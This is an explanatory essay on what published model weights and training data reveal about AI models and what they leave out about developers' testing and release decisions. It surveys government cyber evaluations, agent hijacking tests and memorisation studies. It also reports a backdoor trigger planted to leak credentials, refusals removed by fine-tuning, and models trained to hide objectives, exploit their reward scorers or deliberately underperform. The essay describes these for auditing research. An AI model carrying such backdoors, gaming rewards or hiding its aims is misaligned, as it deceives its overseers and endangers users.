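# Publishing training data and model weights: what it shows about an AI model and what it leaves out about the developer's internal governance

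## Model files and the decisions behind them

AI developers publish two kinds of material about their models. Some put the model's files on the internet, where anyone may download, run and alter them. Others keep the files on their servers, sell access, and publish reports on how they tested the model and why they thought it safe to release. Both practices are called transparency, and researchers who score developers on transparency give credit for both. The files are evidence about the model, but not necessarily about how people inside the company tested it, weighed its risks and approved its release. Those people may or may not have written an account of that work for outsiders.

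The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights (the numbers that determine how a model computes its outputs) of its 2026 model Kimi K3 together with a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A laboratory with enough hardware can now question K3 in any way it likes and retrain it. The weights don't show what Moonshot's staff tested before the release, or which results would have made them hold the model back. The American company Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude Opus 5, but it has published a *System Card* (2026) on the tests it ran before release. In it, Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, another of its models, and has no new worrying tendencies to act against its developer's intentions. Readers can examine that reasoning but cannot repeat the tests on their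 own copy of the model.

### The parts of a model

A language model predicts which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a text. Its architecture is the fixed set of calculations it performs, and its weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The weights start out random. Training code gives the model passages from the training data, measures its error in predicting each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After this has been repeated over trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned. Developers usually save intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

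This stage, pre-training, produces a base model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks that software can grade automatically. Refusals of dangerous requests come largely from post-training, so a developer who publishes only the pre-training data leaves out much of what explains how the model responds to users.

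With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, whatever else the developer publishes or withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and the code and settings used to build it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical paper that compared how well models find faults in papers, shows the practical difference. Its authors ran the open-weight models on their own servers and reached the closed ones through the providers' APIs. The paper lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time.

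"Open source" is a looser term. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) notes that experts disagree about what it means for AI. Some warn of "openwashing", in which developers claim the label without following the practices. Developers most often leave out the training data. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), researchers at the security firm F5 Labs complain that developers of Chinese open-weight models usually do not disclose theirs.

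### Six questions about internal governance

Internal governance is how a developer tests its models, judges their risks, decides on release and oversees its own conduct. Six questions cover most of it.

1. Which tests did the developer run? Anthropic (2026), in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, named evaluations of the model's abilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research, and of the risk of serious misalignment, meaning that the model might pursue ends its developer never intended.

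2. What did red-teaming find? Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, and an answer describes how far they got. Outsiders supplied a finding of this sort for Kimi K3. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or to carry out offensive cyber operations, as TechInformed reported.

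3. What risk did the developer accept? Anthropic (2026), in its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5, rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In releasing it, the company accepted the increase.

4. Who decided? An answer names the person or committee with the power to stop the release and records any objections. An invented example would be that the chief executive approved the release on 3 March, on the advice of a safety committee, with one member dissenting.

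5. What ethical review took place? Such a review looks for wrongs that a test of the model would miss, for instance to the workers who read violent text in order to label it. An answer (again invented) might be that an outside board examined those workers' pay and their exposure to such text, and required changes to both.

6. What happened in-house before and after release? Staff may use a model inside the company long before customers see it, a practice known as internal deployment, and the developer may revise its account later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives part of an answer in a dated list of changes. On 10 February the company linked the card to a new report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It also reworded a promise about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match what it had originally committed to.

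Outsiders who have the weights can test and red-team the model themselves. They may learn more or less about it than the developer knew when it released the model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), an early attempt to classify the contents of a release, shows where information about governance tends to be left out. It sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. It also divides what a developer can release into three overlapping categories. Model access covers the weights and the ability to query, adapt and study the model. Components for risk analysis include the training data, how the developer chose it, information about the crowdworkers who helped to adapt the model, and evaluation results. Components for replication include the training code, a technical paper,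 configuration settings and measurements logged during training. The overlap matters because replicating a model exactly requires its original training data, which the paper places under risk analysis.

Her second category covers the tests a developer ran and touches on the treatment of workers, but it omits the approval of a release and the level of risk the developer accepted. The evaluation results she lists are also for the base model, while developers now rely on post-training and filters around the model for much of their safety case.

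Solaiman's examples show how little can be learned about a model's release from its files. In 2019 OpenAI published its model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and did research internally and with partners between releases. The model files do not contain that research. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, so a public copy of a model does not prove that its developer had decided to release it.

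### The argument about source code

Lawyers and computer scientists had much the same dispute before large language models existed. Governments and banks were handing decisions on tax audits, visas and credit to software, and legal scholars called for more transparency, most obviously through publishing the source code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) replied that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to demonstrate that a process is fair. The paper sought "procedural regularity" as a baseline, meaning that the decision-maker announces rules and applies them consistently in every case.

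The paper's main example, the lottery for US diversity visas, shows why publishing code is not enough. Suppose the government publishes a program that gives each applicant a random number and awards visas to the lowest numbers. A corrupt official could run it a thousand times and keep the draw in which a friend wins. Nobody could detect the fraud by reading the code, because the code has no flaw, and rerunning it would produce different winners anyway. Reading code is also unreliable. Unauthorised code sat in Juniper's network devices for years despite expert review. Rice's theorem sets a mathematical limit as well, since no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Operators also change their systems, so the published version may be obsolete by the time anyone has analysed it.

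The claim that disclosure is often unnecessary rests on cryptography. An agency can use its secret decision rule to compute a short string, called a commitment, and a matching key. It publishes the string and keeps the rule and the key secret. Nobody can recover the rule from the string, and the agency cannot later produce a different rule that fits. If a court demands the rule, the agency hands it over with the key, and the court checks that they match the string. The agency can also commit to the facts of a case and to its outcome. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the public that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed outcome, without revealing any of the three. For the lottery, officials would draw one starting number in public, by dice for example, and the program would compute every other random number from it. Anyone with the inputs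 could then replay the draw.

This establishes that the agency followed its rule, but Kroll and colleagues were clear that a faithfully followed rule can still be bad policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argued against them that bias often comes from wider social processes outside the code, which technical guarantees do not address.

Kroll and colleagues observed that source-code review works poorly for machine learning, because the code shows only how the system learns, while the rule it applies emerges from the data. Publishing the weights solves this in one sense, since the weights and the architecture together are the complete rule. But weights are far harder to read than code. A programmer can find the line in a credit program that rejects applicants under 21, but a language model has no such line, and whatever makes it refuse one request and grant another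 may be spread across billions of numbers.

Some of the old objections are weaker for a downloaded model, because the copy does not change unless its owner changes it, and a person who runs it at home knows which model gave the answer, provided the file is genuine. In a joint paper described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check the file's cryptographic signature before they test anything, since tests can establish how a model behaves but not whether it is the one its developer published. The security firm ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the risk by planting a hidden trigger in an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented computer. When the trigger appeared, the altered model disclosed a project's credentials.

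The central objection, though, applies more strongly to models than to code. The lottery program at least helps choose the winners, while a model's weights play no part in the decision to release them. People make that decision based on test results, company policy and commercial pressure, and a company could release the same file after six months of testing or after an afternoon. The decision can also involve more than whether to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Even someone who obtained the weights could not learn from them why the company chose to restrict those tasks and not others.

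A developer also does not have to publish weights to prove that it kept to its own rules. It could lodge a commitment to its risk threshold (the level of danger at which it promises to withhold a model) before testing begins, and open it to an auditor afterwards. The auditor would then know that nobody had moved the threshold after seeing the results. Kroll and colleagues wrote about automated decisions and did not propose this use. Their stronger tool, the zero-knowledge proof, would not work here because it needs a computation to check, and a release decision is a human judgement. Outsiders can also test a model without public weights. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released it for download. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the institutes also tested closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers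 cannot do.

### What only the files permit

The case for publishing the files starts from a different worry, that the developer's account may be mistaken or untrue. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues trace to him the modern consensus in computer security against "security by obscurity", which means relying on secrecy as the main defence. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and the more people look, the sooner one of them will find and report it. Hall and colleagues argue that much of what computer security has learned applies to transparency in AI generally.

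Kroll and colleagues rank black-box testing, in which the examiner sees only inputs and outputs, as the least powerful way of checking software. They note that an examiner who can see inside can run every black-box test and also design better ones. Someone who has a model's weights can remove the provider's filters, repeat a prompt ten thousand times under identical conditions, or retrain the model to see whether its refusals survive. If a developer claims that its model cannot help to build a weapon, outsiders with the weights can try to disprove the claim, which even a candid system card would not let them do.

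*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two set-ups of K3. The first ran on Moonshot's own service, with the provider's filter on and the model reasoning before it answered. The second ran the official weights on a third party's servers, without the filter or the reasoning. Because the set-ups differed in several ways, a difference in their results cannot be attributed to the filter alone. But Agarwal could not have tested the unfiltered version without either public weights or Moonshot's cooperation.

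A developer can release a model's weights and also publish an account of its safety testing. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) includes such an account for the company's open-weight model, Inkling. One of its arguments for open models is that they make training choices open to inspection. This slightly overstates what weights reveal. An outsider with the weights can study the effects of those choices, but needs the data and the code to see the choices themselves.

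The argument from many eyes also assumes that people study the code and that developers fix the faults promptly. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has noted that open code improves security only if both happen. Both are harder with large models. Few people own hardware that can run a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and once others have copied the files, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the flawed one.

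## What outsiders can learn from published weights

Researchers who download a model's weights can study them without asking the developer. They run their own tests, train the model further to see how its behavior changes, examine the numbers it computes as it runs, and try to recover its training text. Each of these methods has revealed facts that developers had not published.

### Testing without the developer's consent

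Two government bodies test open-weight models: NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how such a test works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. To check this set-up, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results.

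Z.ai had reported no results on cyberattack skills, on safeguards, or on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tested all of these. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build exploits for the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

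Outside results can also differ from the developer's. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 Pro model put it level with American models about two months old. When CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026, it found performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. To reach a single figure, CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model solves the task with probability

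p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results, then puts them on a scale where a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had roughly three times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task.

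This does not show that DeepSeek misreported anything. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91%, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result. V4 Pro fell further behind on tests missing from DeepSeek's report. On CAISI's private PortBench, for example, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60%. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick unflattering ones after seeing the results. DeepSeek may have trained its model harder on the skills that public benchmarks measure, or it may have chosen to report the benchmarks on which the model did well, and the scores cannot show which.

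AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

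Irregular, another evaluator, reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model in the same range as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although GLM-5.2 completed none of the challenges in Irregular's two suites of long attacks. CAISI had also judged the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. A mistake is less likely when three organisations using different tests agree, but all three estimates could still be too low. AISI says it made no special effort to bring out the models' full abilities through prompts, tools or further training (known as elicitation), and that it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

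Downloaded copies do not change, so testers can also compare models over time. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 before Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and NIST reports that the newer model was only a modest improvement.

Testers have less freedom before the weights are public. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 ahead of its open-weight release, its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Their overall rating of its hacking ability therefore rests on one benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so this shows that K3 can attack small, badly protected systems when someone directs it to and gives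 it initial access.

### Training the model further

Someone who has the weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning. A researcher collects prompts paired with desired answers, briefly trains the model on them, and tests the altered model. To save computing power, many researchers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional numbers that modify their effect, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

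Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place during its tests, and warns that its results therefore give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A developer can test the effect of fine-tuning away refusals before release, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

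Fine-tuning can also reveal what the developer's own training had concealed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) examined three models that ordinarily reproduced very little text from copyrighted books. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, they produced long word-for-word passages from books by other writers. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, drew out Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's did. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had almost no such effect. Atwood's sentences don't appear in Murakami's or Woolf's novels, so the models must have stored them already, which a developer who tested only the finished assistant would have missed.

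A behaviour is harder to find when it appears only in circumstances the tester does not know about. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples, which need not closely resemble the hidden behaviour. The tester does not have to search through thousands of prompts for the trigger. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with other auditing methods.

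Results from a retrained model show what someone could make from the published weights, which may behave quite differently without retraining. Retraining can also teach a model new things, so a researcher needs a control, such as the machine-written stories, to separate what the model had already learned from what the experiment added. If retraining doesn't bring out a dangerous skill, the model may lack it, or a better-equipped tester might still find it.

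### Reading the numbers inside

As a model processes a text, each layer computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which depend on the prompt even though the weights stay the same. A customer of a hosted model normally sees only the output, but a researcher who runs the weights can record every activation or change some of them partway through the computation.

Researchers hope to find information in a model's activations that is missing from its answers. In an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a user asks a model to state the user's gender, and the model replies that it has no information about it. During that refusal, its activations contain strong signals for "female". One tool for finding such signals is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers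 then try to interpret.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this objective then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result suggests that access helps, but the experiment was small, with four teams and one model. It also does not show how much the weights alone would help, because the successful teams had the training data too.

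For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with an AI system in place of the human teams. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

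The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. For one hidden behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one run out of 16 by conversation, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the better prompting tools.

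These figures weaken the claim that outsiders need to see inside a model to audit it, but they do not show that outsiders can manage without the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues class the best tools as "black-box", but these tools require the tester to control the exact form of the input, for example by removing the markers that separate user from assistant. Anyone running the weights can do that, but a hosted service may not allow it. The investigator also used its tools poorly, never trying the plain version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Skilled people might get more from the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform in tests.

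### Recovering the training text

A model can memorise parts of its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models to measure how much of 200 books from Books3 they had memorised. Several developers are known to have used Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks.

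Their method takes a passage of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), gives the model the first 50, and calculates the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99).

A product of 50 probabilities is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book. Because they had the weights, they could get all the probabilities for a passage from one pass through the model, instead of prompting it thousands of times to look for a match.

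They also checked whether the method counted good guesses as memorization. They ran it with Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data cutoff. Only copyright notices and popular quotations crossed the threshold. In one of the books, a novel, no other passage came within ten orders of magnitude of the threshold.

The results varied greatly by model and book. For two books, the table gives the share that each model could reproduce at three levels of probability. The developers had trained all three models on Books3.

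| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
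| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the whole of *Harry Potter* by giving it a fragment of the book's first sentence and supplying the chapter headings when it stopped. But most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the 200 books tested.

Extraction can reveal training data that a developer has not disclosed. The developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had not said whether they used Books3. Cooper and colleagues extracted distinctive text from all three models and concluded that each had very likely learned from at least parts of some books in the collection. The models could have learned the text from another source, since famous passages appear on many websites. Failure to extract a book is even weaker evidence that a model did not train on it. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of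 all three models in the table, yet extraction recovered almost none of it.

The finding is also good evidence that Meta took a legal risk in releasing Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a book may itself count as a copy of the book under US copyright law, in which case every download could be an infringing distribution. They counted 105,029 downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025 alone. The weights do not show whether anyone at Meta measured this risk before the release, or who decided it was worth taking.

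*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that most earlier measurements counted only exact matches, which leaves out copies that differ by a comma. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) finds that book extraction remains a risk for closed models too, despite the safeguards on hosted services. Open weights let researchers control how the model chooses each token, so they can measure memorisation more systematically.

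Other researchers have tried to work out the character of the training data without relying on memorised passages. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with two sets of weights, from before and after fine-tuning. The difference between them, θ_after − θ_before, is a direction in which the fine-tuning moved the model. Any candidate text, if used for training, would also push the weights in some direction, g(x). Their method searches a large pool of public text for a set B of examples whose combined push best matches the real movement, by making

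Σ g(x) · (θ_after − θ_before), summed over every x in B,

as large as possible. The fine-tuned model supplies any labels the examples need.

One experiment used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. A copy trained on 1,000 passages that the method picked from Wikipedia reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for randomly picked passages and 88% for the real training data. On a task with 14 categories, the method reached only 60%, against 88% for the real data. With a Llama model of three billion weights, training on the chosen texts again produced a much better model than training on random ones, but by the paper's own measures the chosen texts were hardly any more similar to the real data. The method finds substitute text that has a similar effect on the model, so it is more useful for copying the model's abilities than for learning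 whose writing the developer used.

Follow-up work in 2026 tried to infer the broad composition of the data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several domains. They blend the weights from before and after fine-tuning to imitate the missing checkpoints, then look for geometric traces of each domain. At best, their estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for the model BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tries to identify the subject area of fine-tuning data from the model's files alone. It also notes that tests of whether a developer trained a language model on a specific text often do barely better than chance. Outsiders can thus recover some passages word for word and, for small fine-tuned models, a rough outline of the data, but they have no comparable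 method for listing the contents of a large model's original training set.

### The file and the deployed product

People who use a model on its developer's website are using more than its weights. The developer usually adds standing instructions, filters that screen questions and answers, and monitoring that can lead to account bans. It may also connect the model to web search or other tools. None of this is in the weights, so testing them alone can make the product look more dangerous than it is, or miss dangers that come from the tools.

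CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service for its GLM-5.2 report, and it says results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards. Differences in setup also affect its comparison with American models, which answered fewer sensitive questions about biology than GLM-5.2 did. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers meet, and GLM-5.2 as it would run on a private server, without added filters. This is the right comparison for someone choosing a model to misuse, since those are the versions available. It does not show that the American developers trained their models to refuse more reliably, because the filters may account for some of the refusals.

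In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can enforce an output filter on a copy that runs on someone else's computer. A developer might therefore describe its filters accurately in a safety report but say little about the model that most downloaders will run. A downloader can check the file's signature to confirm that it is genuine, but this doesn't show how the developer made it. Even when the training data is also public, the signature doesn't show whether the weights came from that data.

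### What the weights do not record

Weights preserve some of a model's history. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* describes work by Horwitz and colleagues, who reconstructed a family tree of fine-tuned models from their weights and, given several LoRA versions of one model, recovered the original. An outsider could use such methods to question a developer's claim to have built a model from scratch. But only training leaves these marks, so weights contain no record of safety tests, which run the model without changing it. They also don't include the versions that the developer trained and rejected, or any proposal to delay the release.

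Outsiders cannot reliably infer a developer's intentions from its model's behaviour. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped to build exploits. Z.ai may have worried about the first and permitted the second, tried to prevent both and succeeded only with the first, or decided that security professionals need help with exploits. The refusals might even have come partly from training data written by another company's model.

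Outside tests run after a release also do not show what the developer knew beforehand. CAISI dated its report 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have run similar tests before the release, seen the same results and accepted the risk. It may instead have used weaker tests that missed the problem, or not tested for it at all. Its published results do not show which of these happened, because a company can run a test without reporting it. Outsiders' tools also improve as they study a model, so a skill they bring out a year later may have been undetectable at release. To judge whether Z.ai acted carelessly, an investigator would need its dated test records and an account of what the people who approved the release had read.

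## What outsiders can learn from published training data

Someone who has only a model's weights can recover scattered passages of its training text. If the developer also publishes the data, outsiders can search it for a particular book, measure how much of the text came from each website, and check whether it includes questions from a benchmark. In several cases they have found material that the people who assembled the data had missed.

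### Full copies, links and summaries

A developer can publish the training documents, a list of links to them, or a description in prose. Only a full copy lets outsiders run any search they like and repeat one another's counts on identical text. C4's creators at first published only scripts for rebuilding the dataset, a large collection of English web pages, and the scripts cost thousands of dollars to run. Dodge, Sap and colleagues later put a copy online for anyone to download (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021).

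LAION-5B, from the nonprofit organisation LAION, is a list of 5.8 billion links to images, each with a caption. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the organisation analysed the pictures and then discarded its copies, so users must download them from the original websites. This gives people some control, because deleting a picture from a website removes it from later downloads. However, two researchers who download the collection a year apart may study different data. Zingg and colleagues add that the owner of a linked page can replace its contents, so an attacker could slip harmful material into a model's training. In 2023 LAION computed a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Researchers can use these hashes to detect substituted images, but not to recover deleted ones.

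A prose summary allows far fewer checks than a searchable copy of the data. OpenAI described the data for its 2020 model GPT-3 as 60% filtered web pages, 22% a second web collection, 8% each from two collections of books, and 3% English Wikipedia. A reader learns that the model was trained on books, but cannot find out which ones, search for a phone number, or check whether benchmark questions appear in the data. The summaries that EU law requires from some developers are closer to this description than to a searchable copy.

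### Counting and searching

No one can read a corpus of this size, so researchers write programs that count and search. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did both on ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. They counted by splitting a corpus among many processors and adding up the results. They found duplicates by hashing every document and looking for repeated hashes, which takes much less memory than comparing full texts. For searches, they built an index that lists the documents containing each word.

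About half the documents in RedPajama, an attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. In The Pile, another corpus, nearly 1% of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long because someone had cut a set of mathematics exercises to that length. The largest corpus examined, mC4-en, held an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. Researchers who checked samples by hand found that 92% of the email matches were genuine but only 66% of the phone matches, so the phone number estimate is much rougher. The team then building Dolma, a newer corpus, used such results to find bugs in how it removed duplicates.

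These findings describe corpora, which may differ from the data a particular model was trained on. For six of the ten corpora, Elazar and colleagues warn that the best-known model associated with the corpus was trained on a different version, or on private data that the corpus only imitates. A phone number in RedPajama is therefore weak evidence that Meta trained Llama on that number.

In the earlier study of C4, Dodge and colleagues counted the corpus's sources and found that Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. Many of these were probably machine translations, and models trained on C4 learned some of their English from them. The corpus also contained about 34 million tokens from US military sites. In a sample of pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United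 States, and India had 3.4% as many pages as the US. Server location is an imperfect guide to where a writer lives, but the gap is very large.

In the same study, Dodge and colleagues examined the pages that C4's creators had removed. One filter deleted any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. In a sample of the deleted pages, less than a third fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science or law. Using a statistical model of dialect, the researchers estimated that the filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. They could measure this only because they had rebuilt the corpus without the filter. A developer who publishes only the final, filtered data hides this kind of damage, probably without meaning to.

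It is harder to show that something in the data caused a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a model trained on C4, 294,000 questions that each required a choice between people of two ethnicities. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The two results are consistent, but the researchers say they did not establish a causal link. To do that, someone would have to train a second model on altered data and compare the two.

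### Tracing an answer to its sources

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent tool that starts from a model's answer and works back to the training data. It was built for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or breaking a word.
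2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. For each one it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, P(t₁) × P(t₂) × … × P(tₙ), and a low product indicates a long or unusual phrase. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens yields 23 stretches.
3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines excerpts from the same document.
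5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the whole conversation.

The first step would be too slow if the program scanned the data each time, so Ai2 prepares a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the program finds where it would fall in that order, as you would find a word in a dictionary. The longest match is always at one of the two neighbouring entries. Searches on 98 real conversations averaged 4.46 seconds each.

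When OLMo stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found those words in the training data and linked to the pages, so a user could judge whether the sources were reliable. OLMo also solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. Part of its solution calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found that calculation word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised the calculation, but the match doesn't show that it had seen the whole problem.

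Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. OLMo could have learned the Space Needle's history from hundreds of pages that worded it differently. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, the tool traces a short biography of the singer Celine Dion and matches "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song" as separate pieces. The survey calls such matches memorised content, but the tool doesn't support that strong a claim, because a model could also assemble common phrases afresh.

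Exact matching also misses copies that someone has lightly edited. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each renamed variable breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. A model may therefore have copied its training data even when a search finds no match.

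### Measuring train-test overlap

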